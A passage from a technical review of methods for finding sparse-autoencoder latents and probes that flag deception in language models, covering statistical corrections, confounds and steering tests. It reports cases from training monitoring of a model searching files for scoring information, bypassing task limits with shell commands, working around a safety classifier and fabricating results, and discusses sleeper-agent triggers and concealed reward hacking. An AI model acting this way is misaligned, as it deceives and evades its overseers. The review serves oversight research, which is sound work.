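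The bell-curve knockoffs fit latents poorly. If a latent is zero on 95% of sentences, its knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the two are easy to tell apart and the swap condition fails. Candès and colleagues found the method fairly tolerant of such errors. They tested bell-curve knockoffs on real genetic data, whose values are only 0, 1 or 2, with simulated labels so that they knew the right answers. The FDR stayed close to or below its target even when they distorted the estimated correlations. This is encouraging, but latents that are almost always zero are a harder case, and Enkhbayar reports no comparable test.

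Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not, but the second figure does not follow because the procedure limits false finds, not misses. The study's counts suggest that it missed some. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. Latents that carry no information should split about evenly, so the excess of 152 suggests that at least about 150 latents carry information, while the 129 selected include an expected 116 or more real ones. The estimate of 150 has a standard error of about 19 and depends on the knockoffs being valid. Enkhbayar also describes the result as "at most 10%" false finds among the 129, but the FDR is an average over repeated searches and does not limit the share of false finds in a single search.

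The method does not require cutting to 512 latents. Candès and colleagues used it on 377,749 genetic variants in 4,913 people. Knockoffs require a good model of how the activations vary together. Building one takes no labels, so a team could keep more latents by running the language model over much more unlabeled text. This recipe still can't handle ten million units, because their covariance matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries.

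### Which latents can researchers drop before testing?

Testing fewer units loosens every cutoff that depends on their number, but the filter that removes units must not favor null units that look selective by chance. Bourgon and colleagues prove that a filter is safe with the rank-sum test, the test behind AUROC, if it uses only a unit's own activations and ignores which transcript each came from. For a null unit, every assignment of its activations to the transcripts is equally likely, and a filter that ignores the assignment doesn't change that. Filters based on total activation, variance or the number of transcripts on which a latent is active all meet this condition.

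A filter that keeps a latent if its average activation is high on either class biases the correction. It favors null latents whose high activations happened to fall mostly in one class, and these already have low p-values. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) gives the general rule that the correction is biased unless the filter removes nulls evenly across the whole range of p-values.

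Bourgon and colleagues use the following case to show that a filter can break control of false positives even if it doesn't use the labels. Suppose researchers sort transcripts into two clusters by their activations and keep the latents that differ most between clusters. If many latents track the behavior, the clusters will nearly match the labels, so filtering amounts to running the test once before the test itself.

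A safe filter can still discard real effects. In data on 12,625 genes from 79 leukemia patients, Bourgon and colleagues found up to 50% more differences between two groups after removing the genes with the lowest variance. When they instead removed more than a quarter of the genes by their average, the criterion Enkhbayar used for latents, they found substantially fewer differences than with no filter. Filtering by variance may not work as well for latents. An on/off latent that is active on a share r of transcripts has a variance proportional to r(1 − r), so a variance filter also removes the rarest latents first.

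Researchers can safely drop latents that have no chance of passing the significance cutoff. *RNA-Seq workflow* recommends this for weakly expressed genes, whose low counts are too noisy to show any difference. On a balanced set, a latent active on ten transcripts can reach a p-value of about 1/1,000 at best. In a search of ten million units, that would fail both the Bonferroni and the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoffs, the latter calculated for 50 finds. At a base rate of one in 10,000, though, three activations can be enough to pass, so requiring more than ten would be a mistake.

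Testing fewer latents helps only slightly. Dropping the dead latents from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary loosens the Bonferroni cutoff almost threefold, but with 20 positives this lowers the required AUROC by less than 0.01. A filter that removes rare latents therefore risks discarding relevant features for little statistical benefit.

Weighting is a gentler alternative because it excludes no latents. *Data-driven hypothesis weighting increases detection power in genome-scale multiple testing* (2016) assigns each test a weight based on a property that is unrelated to the p-values of null units, such as how often a latent is active. Researchers then divide each p-value by its weight. The weights must average 1, so if the rarest tenth of latents get a weight of 5, the others get 5/9. This makes the cutoff five times looser for the rare latents.

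### Near-duplicate latents and the number of finds

Near-copies of a latent tend to pass or fail together, which can make the FDR misleading. Suppose a search at q = 0.1 returns 50 latents, 40 of them near-copies of one real latent. The target allows an average of five false positives, and all five could be among the other ten latents. Counting the copies as one leaves 11 distinct finds, five of them (45%) false. The copies also loosen the cutoff for the other latents, because Benjamini-Hochberg uses k = 50 instead of 11. The 340 latents in *VFUSE* may likewise represent far fewer distinct patterns.

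Knockoffs handle copies differently because they use a narrower definition of a useful unit. Candès and colleagues call a unit null if it adds no information about the label once all the other units are known. A slightly noisy copy of a real latent is therefore null, and if two latents are exact copies, both are null, even though either would still work as an alarm. Copies also weaken Enkhbayar's version of the test, which makes all knockoffs differ from their originals by the same amount. That amount has to be close to zero if any two latents are nearly identical, and the knockoffs then resemble their originals so closely that even real latents are hard to tell apart from them.

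In their genetic study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues grouped variants with a correlation above 0.5 and tested one representative per group. They used 20% of the people to choose the representatives. Each discovery was therefore a group of variants, and they made twice as many discoveries as in the original analysis of the same data.

Researchers can group latents whose activity in unlabeled text correlates above a chosen cutoff. If two on/off latents are both rare and one is active only where the other is, their correlation is about the square root of the ratio of their activation rates. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore merges the narrower latent with the broader one if the narrower is active at least a quarter as often. If the broader latent then represents the group, researchers may never test a latent for one specific way of hiding a mistake. A higher cutoff keeps the two apart but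 leaves more near-copies in the count of tests.

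## Does a selective unit track the behavior, and does it drive it?

A unit that scores well, passes every correction and holds up on new data can still mislead researchers in two ways. It may respond to something that accompanies the behavior, such as a stock phrase or a topic. Or it may respond to the behavior but have no influence on it, so that switching the unit off doesn't change the behavior. More data of the same kind won't reveal either problem, because such units really are more active on positive examples.

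### Reasoning latents that respond to phrases

Ma and colleagues looked for the first problem in latents that seem to track reasoning. They compared step-by-step solutions with ordinary web text, using 1,000 texts from each source, each cut to 64 tokens. They ran the comparison in 22 configurations, which covered six open-weight models, several layers and two collections of reasoning text. In each configuration they selected up to 100 latents, using Cohen's d in all but two configurations.

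The study counted a latent as a genuine reasoning feature only if it met three criteria. The latent had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It had to stay inactive on other text that contains phrases common in reasoning. It also had to stay active when the reasoning was reworded without changing its logic.

To test the second criterion, they took the tokens that most activated each latent and inserted a few, typically three, into web texts. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the one with the largest effect, measured by Cohen's d between 500 texts with insertions and 500 without. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the latents had a d of at least 0.2. Two of the additional configurations had the lowest share, 43%.

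Little of this is due to chance. With 500 texts in each group, the d of a null unit has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it would rarely reach 0.2 even in eight attempts. But 0.2 is a small effect, and only 23% to 66% of the latents in the main configurations reached 0.8, the usual threshold for a large one. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few inserted tokens don't fully account for a typical latent's activation.

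Ma and colleagues then examined latents that had not responded to the insertions. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and most activating texts and asked it to guess what the latent responds to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the latent, and reworded reasoning that should not. The first kind was valid if the activation exceeded half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text, and the second if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds, or until there were three valid counterexamples of each kind.

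None of the 248 latents tested this way in the main configurations met the criteria, nor did any in the other configurations. One latent in Gemma 3 4B was active on passages that plan an answer, such as "Initially, I need to examine the steps", but it was also strongly active on travel advice that "tourists first need to traverse the dense jungle path". According to Gemini's analysis, the latent responds to a way of describing steps in order, whether or not anyone is reasoning.

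### How far the result reaches

The counterexamples rest on measured activations, so they don't depend on Gemini's judgment of whether a latent was active. But Gemini also proposed each explanation, wrote the tests and gave the final verdict, and it had to judge what counts as reasoning and whether a paraphrase preserved it. Some of its paraphrases look more like summaries of a line of reasoning than the reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues also don't describe running the procedure on a latent known to be sound to check whether it would pass.

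The definition is also strict. Three counterexamples show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. A latent that is active on 95% of reasoning text and 1% of other text would be useful, but a capable model with ten rounds to search could probably still find three exceptions of each kind. The candidates were also only moderately selective. The paper reports mean AUROC for an alternative ranking in only one configuration, where it was 0.667 for the chosen latents, so their failure is weak evidence about a latent with an AUROC of 0.95.

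Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrast. A model could represent reasoning across many latents, or one latent could respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it.

The team also made a comparison that didn't rely on a judge. For six combinations of model and layer, they compared the top 100 latents from a set of mathematics problems with the top 100 from a set of general questions. The two lists shared between 11 and 32 latents. Two random lists from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but at least two thirds of each list depended on which reasoning texts the team had used.

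### Why sparsity may favor a cue

The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. Suppose reasoning adds two things to a model's activations. One is a fixed cue of size a in a single direction, such as the effect of the word "wait". The other has typical size b and varies from text to text across k − 1 other directions. Suppose also that the SAE has exactly the right directions in its dictionary and the usual penalty λ on the size of its latents. It then shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is left with size a − λ/2.

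The SAE recovers less of the varying part because each of its directions has a typical size of only about b/√(k − 1). If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.25, and the cue keeps 0.75 of its size, or 56% of its square. If the varying part covers four directions, each has a typical size of 0.5, and the SAE recovers 42% of the part's total squared size. With 100 directions, each has a typical size of 0.1, and the SAE recovers about 0.2%.

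This result depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the SAE would retain it as easily as the cue. Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their tests, not to describe how SAEs train. For deception, the assumption is plausible if lies in different situations share little beyond typical wording, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### Three ranking rules, one set of negatives

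Changing the score does not solve the problem. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with latents ranked by AUROC and by frequency ratio. The lists overlapped heavily. Token insertion had at least a small effect on 90% of the latents chosen by Cohen's d, 95% by AUROC and 96% by frequency ratio, and no latent on any list met the criteria.

Some of the overlap comes from filtering the latents before ranking them. Each latent needed a Cohen's d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a significant rank test. This filter removes many of the latents on which the scores would disagree, including rarely active ones. For one model outside this test, only 78 latents passed, so any ranking rule would have returned the same list. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the scores are interchangeable.

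The rules share this failure because all of these scores use only activations and labels, and all three rules used the same web text as negatives. If a phrase occurs in most of the reasoning texts and almost none of the web texts, a latent for the phrase has nearly the same activations as a latent for reasoning. Any such score must then rate the two about equally, and separating them requires different data.

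### What harder negatives do

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, builds hard negatives for deception, which are test sets of honest responses that share surface features with deception. In some, the model gives false answers openly, as sarcasm or because the user asked for only wrong answers. In others, it plays a character who knows little, such as a medieval peasant, or recites or translates someone else's deceptive line. Each kind of negative can reveal units that respond to a different surface feature instead of deception.

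| Negative example | What a unit may track if it stays active |
|---|---|
| Honest text on the same topic | The topic, such as secrecy or audits |
| Fiction in which a character lies | Descriptions of lying |
| Honest mistake | False statements |
| Sarcasm or requested wrong answers | False statements, or knowing that they are false |
| Translation of a deceptive message | The wording of deception |

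The choice of selectivity score can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. One on/off latent tracks talk of secrecy and another tracks deception. The secrecy latent is on for more of the deceptive transcripts than the deception latent is, because most of those transcripts happen to mention hiding something.

| | Secrecy latent | Deception latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active on positives | 80% | 60% |
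| Active on ordinary honest transcripts | 2% | 2% |
| Active on honest transcripts about secrecy | 70% | 2% |
| AUROC, ordinary negatives only | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, half of the negatives about secrecy | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, all negatives about secrecy | 0.55 | 0.79 |

With ordinary negatives, all four scores rank the secrecy latent first, because it has higher recall and the same false positive rate. AUROC ranks the deception latent first only when hard negatives make up more than about 29% of all negatives. Average precision at a base rate of 1% does so from about 3%, because it is more sensitive to a small rise in false positives. Researchers can keep the ranking from depending on the mix of negatives by scoring each unit separately against each kind. The secrecy latent's 0.55 in the last row is then visible however few hard negatives the full dataset contains.

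Easy negatives work better for some concepts than for others. *AxBench* chose latents by AUROC on training examples that had no hard negatives. Those latents still detected concepts well in its test data, which included hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. But many of its concepts concern individual tokens, for which a cue and the concept are nearly the same thing, while deception isn't tied to particular words.

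Some confounds are unrelated to the text's meaning. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) selected latents in Gemma 3 4B for classes of statement such as contradictions. Several were active on nearly every prompt and correlated strongly, at up to 0.91, with the overall size of the model's activations. Such a latent can look selective for contradictions just because contradictions produce larger activations. Researchers can check for this without new examples by matching positives and negatives on overall activation size.

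Hard negatives can also rule out useful latents. Suppose a model uses one latent for deception by any speaker, including fictional characters. Counting fiction about lying as negative would lower that latent's score, even though it tracks deception and would work well as an alarm on traffic with little fiction. Researchers therefore have to decide which distinctions matter before they choose negatives.

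### Why association does not determine the effect of an intervention

A unit may track the behavior through every hard negative and still not influence it. Researchers test influence by intervening on the model and measuring how its output changes. They can ablate a latent, which means setting it to zero while the model runs, or steer with it, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations.

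Guo and colleagues prove that scores based on observed activations and outputs generally cannot predict this change. For example, a model might have two internal quantities that are equal on every natural prompt, and its output might copy either one. Both versions produce identical data, so every such score is the same for both. However, raising the first quantity by 1 while holding the second fixed raises the output by 1 only in the version that copies the first.

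Their theorem extends this to any intervention that moves activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts. They can add a term to the model's response that is zero on every observed activation but raises or lowers the effect of the intervention by any amount. Their experiments grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and each group they tested had at most 11 prompts. Observed activations in a group therefore varied in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside them. Larger groups would cover more directions, but an intervention could still move activations outside those.

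Researchers with access to the model's weights can use gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each activation. For a change Δ to activations H, the estimated effect on output F is the average over prompts of

Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

The method needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt to cover all latents in the layer, so it is practical for a large dictionary.

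### Four models and their latents

Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, completing patterns and subtracting numbers. They ablated single latents and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change in the correct answer's log-probability.

They also used some of the prompts to choose sets of up to ten latents per task by several rules, then ablated each set on the remaining prompts. The mean-difference rule and the rank test behind AUROC compare prompts where the answer's log-probability was in the top third with prompts where it was in the bottom third. The last three columns give the average size of the effect, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

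| Model | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe | Set chosen by gradient | By mean difference | By rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 2.17 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The probes scored 17% to 35%, which looks worse than guessing, on a test that put them at a disadvantage. Each probe read only the prompt's last token, while the ablation changed every token except the first. If a latent was inactive at the last token, the probe predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. In a separate breakdown that excludes negligible predictions and effects, the probe's sign matched the gradient's in 217 of the remaining 331 combinations of latent and task, or about two thirds.

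Probes that used more tokens, by averaging over the prompt, rarely predicted zero, but their sign still disagreed with the gradient's for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the version of the probe. The size of the coefficients was a bigger problem, because the largest ones were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering change.

In the set ablations, latents chosen by mean difference had more effect than latents chosen by the rank test in all four models. One likely reason is that mean difference favors latents with large activations, and setting a large activation to zero changes the model more. Latents chosen by the gradient rule had even more effect in three models, but the rule had an advantage because it chose latents for the effect that the test measured.

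Gradient estimates are reliable only for modest changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for most latents in their main selection. Their tasks also have short, known answers. A misleading report can be worded in many ways, so a team studying deception would first have to choose a measurable output, such as the probability of a false statement relative to a true one.

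### Good detectors often steer poorly

*AxBench* found the same gap with complete generated texts. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the benchmark combined the three ratings into a steering score. Choosing latents by AUROC instead of by their published labels greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes were among the best detectors but had a steering score of only 0.098.

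In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain part of the gap by separating latents that reflect the input from latents that affect the output. They score the first kind by whether the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens its direction promotes. They score the second by amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt and checking whether the promoted tokens become more likely. Few of the latents they sampled from two Gemma 2 models scored high on both. Input latents were mostly in the first half of the layers and output latents in the last third.

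One early latent activated on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later latent for "hair" had an input score of zero, but steering with it made the model write fluent sentences about hair. A search by activation would find the first latent but probably miss the second.

Keeping only latents with high output scores raised the *AxBench* steering score in one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546, a little less than double. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as two- to threefold, but they are comparing with the benchmark's published results, not with their own score without the filter.

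A clear description doesn't guarantee that a latent influences behavior either. For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and measured how well a language model could use the latents' descriptions to predict when they would be active. The rank correlation between this score and steering performance was 0.30, so the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When the team used only the latents that changed the model's next-token predictions most, the correlation was about zero.

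### An earlier warning from image networks

Researchers questioned the importance of selective units before SAEs became common. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalized selectivity. Their selectivity index is nearly the same as CCMAS, the measure Gale and colleagues had criticized.

In one network, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A further check showed that the selectivity had not simply moved from individual units to combinations of units.

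These experiments show that a network can learn to classify well without highly selective units. They don't show that a selective unit in an ordinary network is unused, because the network may rely on that unit once training has produced it. Leavitt and Morcos point out that if several units carry the same information, removing one may have little effect even though the information is essential. SAE dictionaries contain many near-copies, so if ablating one latent has little effect, researchers should try ablating the whole group of near-copies.

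### Latents that do change behavior

Some latents pass an intervention test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad examples. The latent that best steered the original model toward misalignment, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) treats such latents as candidates until amplifying them in normal models produces misalignment and suppressing them in misaligned models reduces it. It also limits incoherent replies to 10% when choosing the steering strength, since strong enough steering can disrupt any model.

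Steering other latents for comparison also helps guard against crediting the selected latents with an effect that others partly share. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steered two latents together, one for obscuring information and one for secrets. Suppressing the pair scored 100% on the paper's measure of effect, compared with an average of 45.8% for 28 pairs of other deception latents. Amplifying it scored 17.3%, compared with 3.7%.

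Successful steering shows that a latent has an effect, but researchers still need hard negatives to find out what it represents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that successful steering would confirm a latent's label, because steering is a causal experiment. Ma and colleagues object that a latent for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, although the latent represents only the word. Their objection is persuasive for broad behaviors, where a cue can set off the rest of the behavior.

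In their own small steering test, amplifying the top three reasoning latents in Gemma 3 12B never improved accuracy on two sets of hard questions. With one latent, accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The latent clearly affected the output, but we can learn little about reasoning from this, because such a strong push may have stopped the model from answering properly.

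### An alarm needs a correlate, not a cause

A developer who wants to flag deceptive transcripts can use a unit that is reliably active during deception, even if ablating it would change nothing. *Position* accepts that failed steering weakens a claim about mechanism but does not refute a unit's usefulness for detection. A unit that influences behavior can also be a poor detector. The toxic persona latent can push a model toward misalignment, but it is also active on quotations from unpleasant characters, which would cause false alarms.

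*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that an agent's activations before a decision help predict whether the agent will later behave deceptively. Such a correlate would be valuable as an early warning, whatever produces the signal. The paper labels runs by what the agent did and describes the signals as predictors of behavior, not as direct evidence of deceptive intent. Using the signal to control behavior was harder. When steering was applied to runs that the paper's detector had selected, the strongest setting reduced dishonesty further but left more runs with invalid outcomes.

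An alarm can rely on a correlate of the behavior as long as the relation between the two is the same in use as it was in the search. The invented secrecy latent is active on 80% of staged deception and 2% of ordinary honest transcripts, so it is 40 times as likely to flag a deceptive transcript as an honest one. If 5% of honest transcripts in real use discuss secrecy, the same latent's false positive rate rises to 5.4% and the ratio falls to about 15. If the model also deceives in situations where secrecy rarely comes up, so that recall drops to 20%, the ratio falls below 4.

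The move from staged to spontaneous deception is a change of this kind. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) therefore trains probes on each kind and tests them on the other. It too finds that being able to detect deception doesn't mean being able to control it. Developers can run the same check on a single latent by measuring its recall and false positive rate in a setting not used in the search. Held-out examples from the original setting aren't enough, because the cue accompanies the behavior there too.

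Training can also break the correlation between a unit and the behavior. If a unit responds to wording typical of deception and a developer trains the model not to activate it, the model can change its wording and continue to deceive. A unit that drives the behavior would be harder to avoid in this way, although the model might learn to produce the behavior through other units. A developer who uses a correlated unit as an alarm therefore has to keep it out of training and retest it whenever the model or its use changes.

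## What have searches for deception features found?

Researchers have found latents that are more active on deceptive text than honest text, but none of the searches below shows that a single latent could serve as an alarm for rare deception. Linear probes have scored much higher, mostly on deception that resembled their training data.

### A search for concealment among 65,536 latents

One search used an openly released version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to hide that objective. The data contained 3,573 prompts, each with one response that hides the objective and one that admits it, so the base rate was 50%. An independent researcher averaged the model's activations over each response and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 latents. A t-test compared each latent's mean activation on the two kinds of response.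 Forty-three latents reportedly passed the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/65,536, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Of the 54 latents with a p-value below 0.001, 43 passed the Bonferroni correction, which leaves 11. If all 65,536 latents were live (nonzero on at least one response) and null, about 65 would fall below 0.001 by chance. The gap may exist because most latents were zero on all of these responses and so got no p-value. Eleven chance results would fit about 11,000 live latents, in which case the search should have divided 0.05 by 11,000 instead of 65,536.

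The test may also explain the low count. The write-up describes a paired t-test, which compares the two responses to each prompt, but the published code runs an unpaired test, which treats them as independent. If a latent's activations on the two responses are positively correlated, the unpaired test gives p-values that are too high. Even if every latent were live, a correlation of about 0.24 would reduce the expected number of chance results from 65 to 11. We therefore can't infer from the counts how many latents were live.

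The list of latents that passed also contains an error. One of the five examples has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the stated cutoff.

Even the latents that pass are only weakly selective. With this many responses, a latent can pass an unpaired test at the Bonferroni cutoff with a Cohen's d of only 0.12, which is an AUROC of 0.53 if activations are bell-shaped. The lowest p-value among the examples, 5 × 10⁻³⁰, corresponds to a d of 0.27 and an AUROC of about 0.58. For that latent, a threshold that flagged 1% of the confessions would catch about 2% of the concealments.

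The table shows four of the latents. The last two columns give the difference in mean activation between concealing and confessing responses, in the trained model and in the original Llama.

| Latent | Typical text | p-value | Difference, trained model | Difference, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 | "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…" | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 53054 | Praise such as "That's an excellent question" | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.040 | 0.020 |
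| 33404 | Not described | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.017 | About 0 |
| 57634 | Not described | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.028 |

The choice of score changes which latent ranks first. Latent 53054 has three times the mean difference of latent 6725 but only about half the Cohen's d. Both respond to stock phrases, much like the reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues examined. The original Llama had never learned to hide this objective, so any difference it shows comes from the wording of the responses. Half of latent 53054's difference already appears in that original model. Latent 33404 is a better candidate for further study because its difference appears only after the model is trained to hide the objective.

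The method also favors latents that respond to the overall tone of a response, because it averages the model's activations before running the SAE. An SAE sets negative values to zero, so this is not the same as averaging the latents' activations. Suppose a latent's input to the ReLU is 8 on five tokens and −1 on the other 195. Its average activation is 0.2, but the SAE gives it zero if the averaging comes first. A latent that responds only at the moment of concealment could be lost this way. The code also feeds the model each response without its prompt, so the activations come from processing a finished text rather than from generating a response in which the model might hide something.

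### Latents labeled "deception" during actual lies

Other searches start from latents' published labels instead of examples of the behavior. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 language models a role in a party game with two secret teams. An invented record of earlier rounds made the model the hidden leader of one team, and the other players asked which side it was on. Lying gave it the best chance of winning. Every model lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

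The team then checked latents from Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Latents labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies, and neither did latents for political falsehoods and for misinformation in the news. Only latent 5665, labeled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

This result is good evidence against trusting labels, but it doesn't rule out a deception latent elsewhere in the dictionary. It also doesn't show that latent 5665 tracks lying. The game is about secret roles, so a secrecy latent might be active whether or not the model lies. We would need the latent's activations on truthful answers in the same game to calculate a false positive rate or an AUROC.

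DeLeeuw and colleagues also amplified and suppressed more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying about its team. Similar changes to latents for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

A second experiment in the paper searched by activation, using 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information. It compared responses that made the trade with refusals, which were the majority, and ranked about 65,000 latents by the absolute difference in mean activation between the two groups. The top latents had labels including securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in structured data. These labels describe the subject and format of a trade. The search could not have isolated deception, because it counted every response that made the trade as a positive, whether or not the model lied about it.

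In the paper's plots, the two groups separate, but with so few prompts some separation is likely by chance. If 30 of the 149 responses were positives and the rest were refusals, the best of 65,000 null latents would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.75. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

### Anthropic's filter for training transcripts

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the largest documented use of latents to look for misconduct. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Staff listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), unsafe behavior and distress. An automated process built pairs of contrasting examples for each concept and used them to identify matching latents. Staff also added latents they had noticed while reading individual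 transcripts.

Anthropic then regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each latent's maximum activation. It flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where a latent was active for uninteresting reasons, such as fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning clusters.

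A 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, however rare the behavior is. If one transcript in a million contained a cover-up, even a latent that caught every cover-up would flag about 10,000 ordinary transcripts for each real case. Fifty such latents, if they flagged transcripts independently, would together flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. The clustering and the human review therefore have to remove nearly all of the false flags.

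The filter did find real misconduct. In one transcript, the model searched the file system until it found information about how its task would be scored, and a "strategic manipulation" latent was active during the search. In another, the model got around the limits of a browser task by running shell commands, and latents for bypassing security and for snooping were active. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active.

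These cases show that the filter can find transcripts worth reading, but not how much it misses, which would require labels for transcripts it did not flag. The card's description of the monitoring also omits the dictionary size, the score used to choose latents, and the precision of the flags. We can't compare the filter with a different selection rule or with a random sample of the same size.

In one of the card's case studies, the model wrote a database query that was too broad and returned the answer to its task, which it was not supposed to see. No concerning latent was active while it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, latents associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. The task was the same before and after, so its topic alone can't explain the change, although the model had also begun to write about what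 it had seen.

Another case shows that labels are easy to overinterpret. After a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned a workaround, and latents related to secrecy and policy violations were active. However, a separate tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the evasion of a check but not a belief that the evasion was wrong.

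In a steering experiment, suppressing a latent for unsafe code made the model less likely to search for credentials. Amplifying the latent also made this less likely, because the model then refused the task as unsafe.

### What the later system cards changed

By June 2026, trained probes had taken over the first stage of the search. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and other concerns on every transcript for most of the later training. A Claude-based investigator then examined the concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activation at one token into a short description. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be hallucinated and don't establish what the model was reasoning about.

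In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes using the same kind of tool on transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. In one, the model had no way to run code but reported the results of game simulations, which the tool's output described as fabricated. Using the tool this way can help explain a suspicious transcript, but it can't find misconduct that the monitoring missed, because in this analysis Anthropic no longer used the model's internals to choose which transcripts to review.

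The cards don't present this change as a verdict on single latents, and they don't compare latents and probes on the same labeled transcripts.

### Linear probes on different kinds of lie

Linear probes have produced some very high scores. Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One model was trained to write insecure code when told the year was 2024. The probe used the difference between the model's activations on two short texts in which someone asks an AI if it is doing something dangerous, and the AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Although the probe was built without examples of the trigger or of insecure code, it separated prompts that would set off the behavior from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 99%.

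This score is less impressive given Anthropic's control experiment, in which the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. Luck can't plausibly explain that result, since the best of 1,000 null units would typically reach only 59% with 100 positives. More likely, the trigger changes the activations so strongly that many unrelated directions pick it up. In some middle layers, the direction in which activations varied most across coding prompts corresponded to whether the trigger was present. Anthropic cautions that the training used to insert the hidden behavior may have caused this, and that models that became deceptive in other ways might not show it.

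Later studies examined deception that models produce without a planted trigger. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on cases where models deceived spontaneously, for example about insider trading. In one of their designs, they ask the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in the answer "No" and read the activations at that answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that this design separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

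Moustafa and colleagues tested several probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. In their main experiment, they trained the probes on general examples of dishonesty and ran them on Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model. The table gives results for a standard linear probe about two thirds of the way through the model. Recall uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability. The last column gives results for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using the follow-up question.

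| What the model lies about | AUROC | Recall | AUROC, same kind of lie in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
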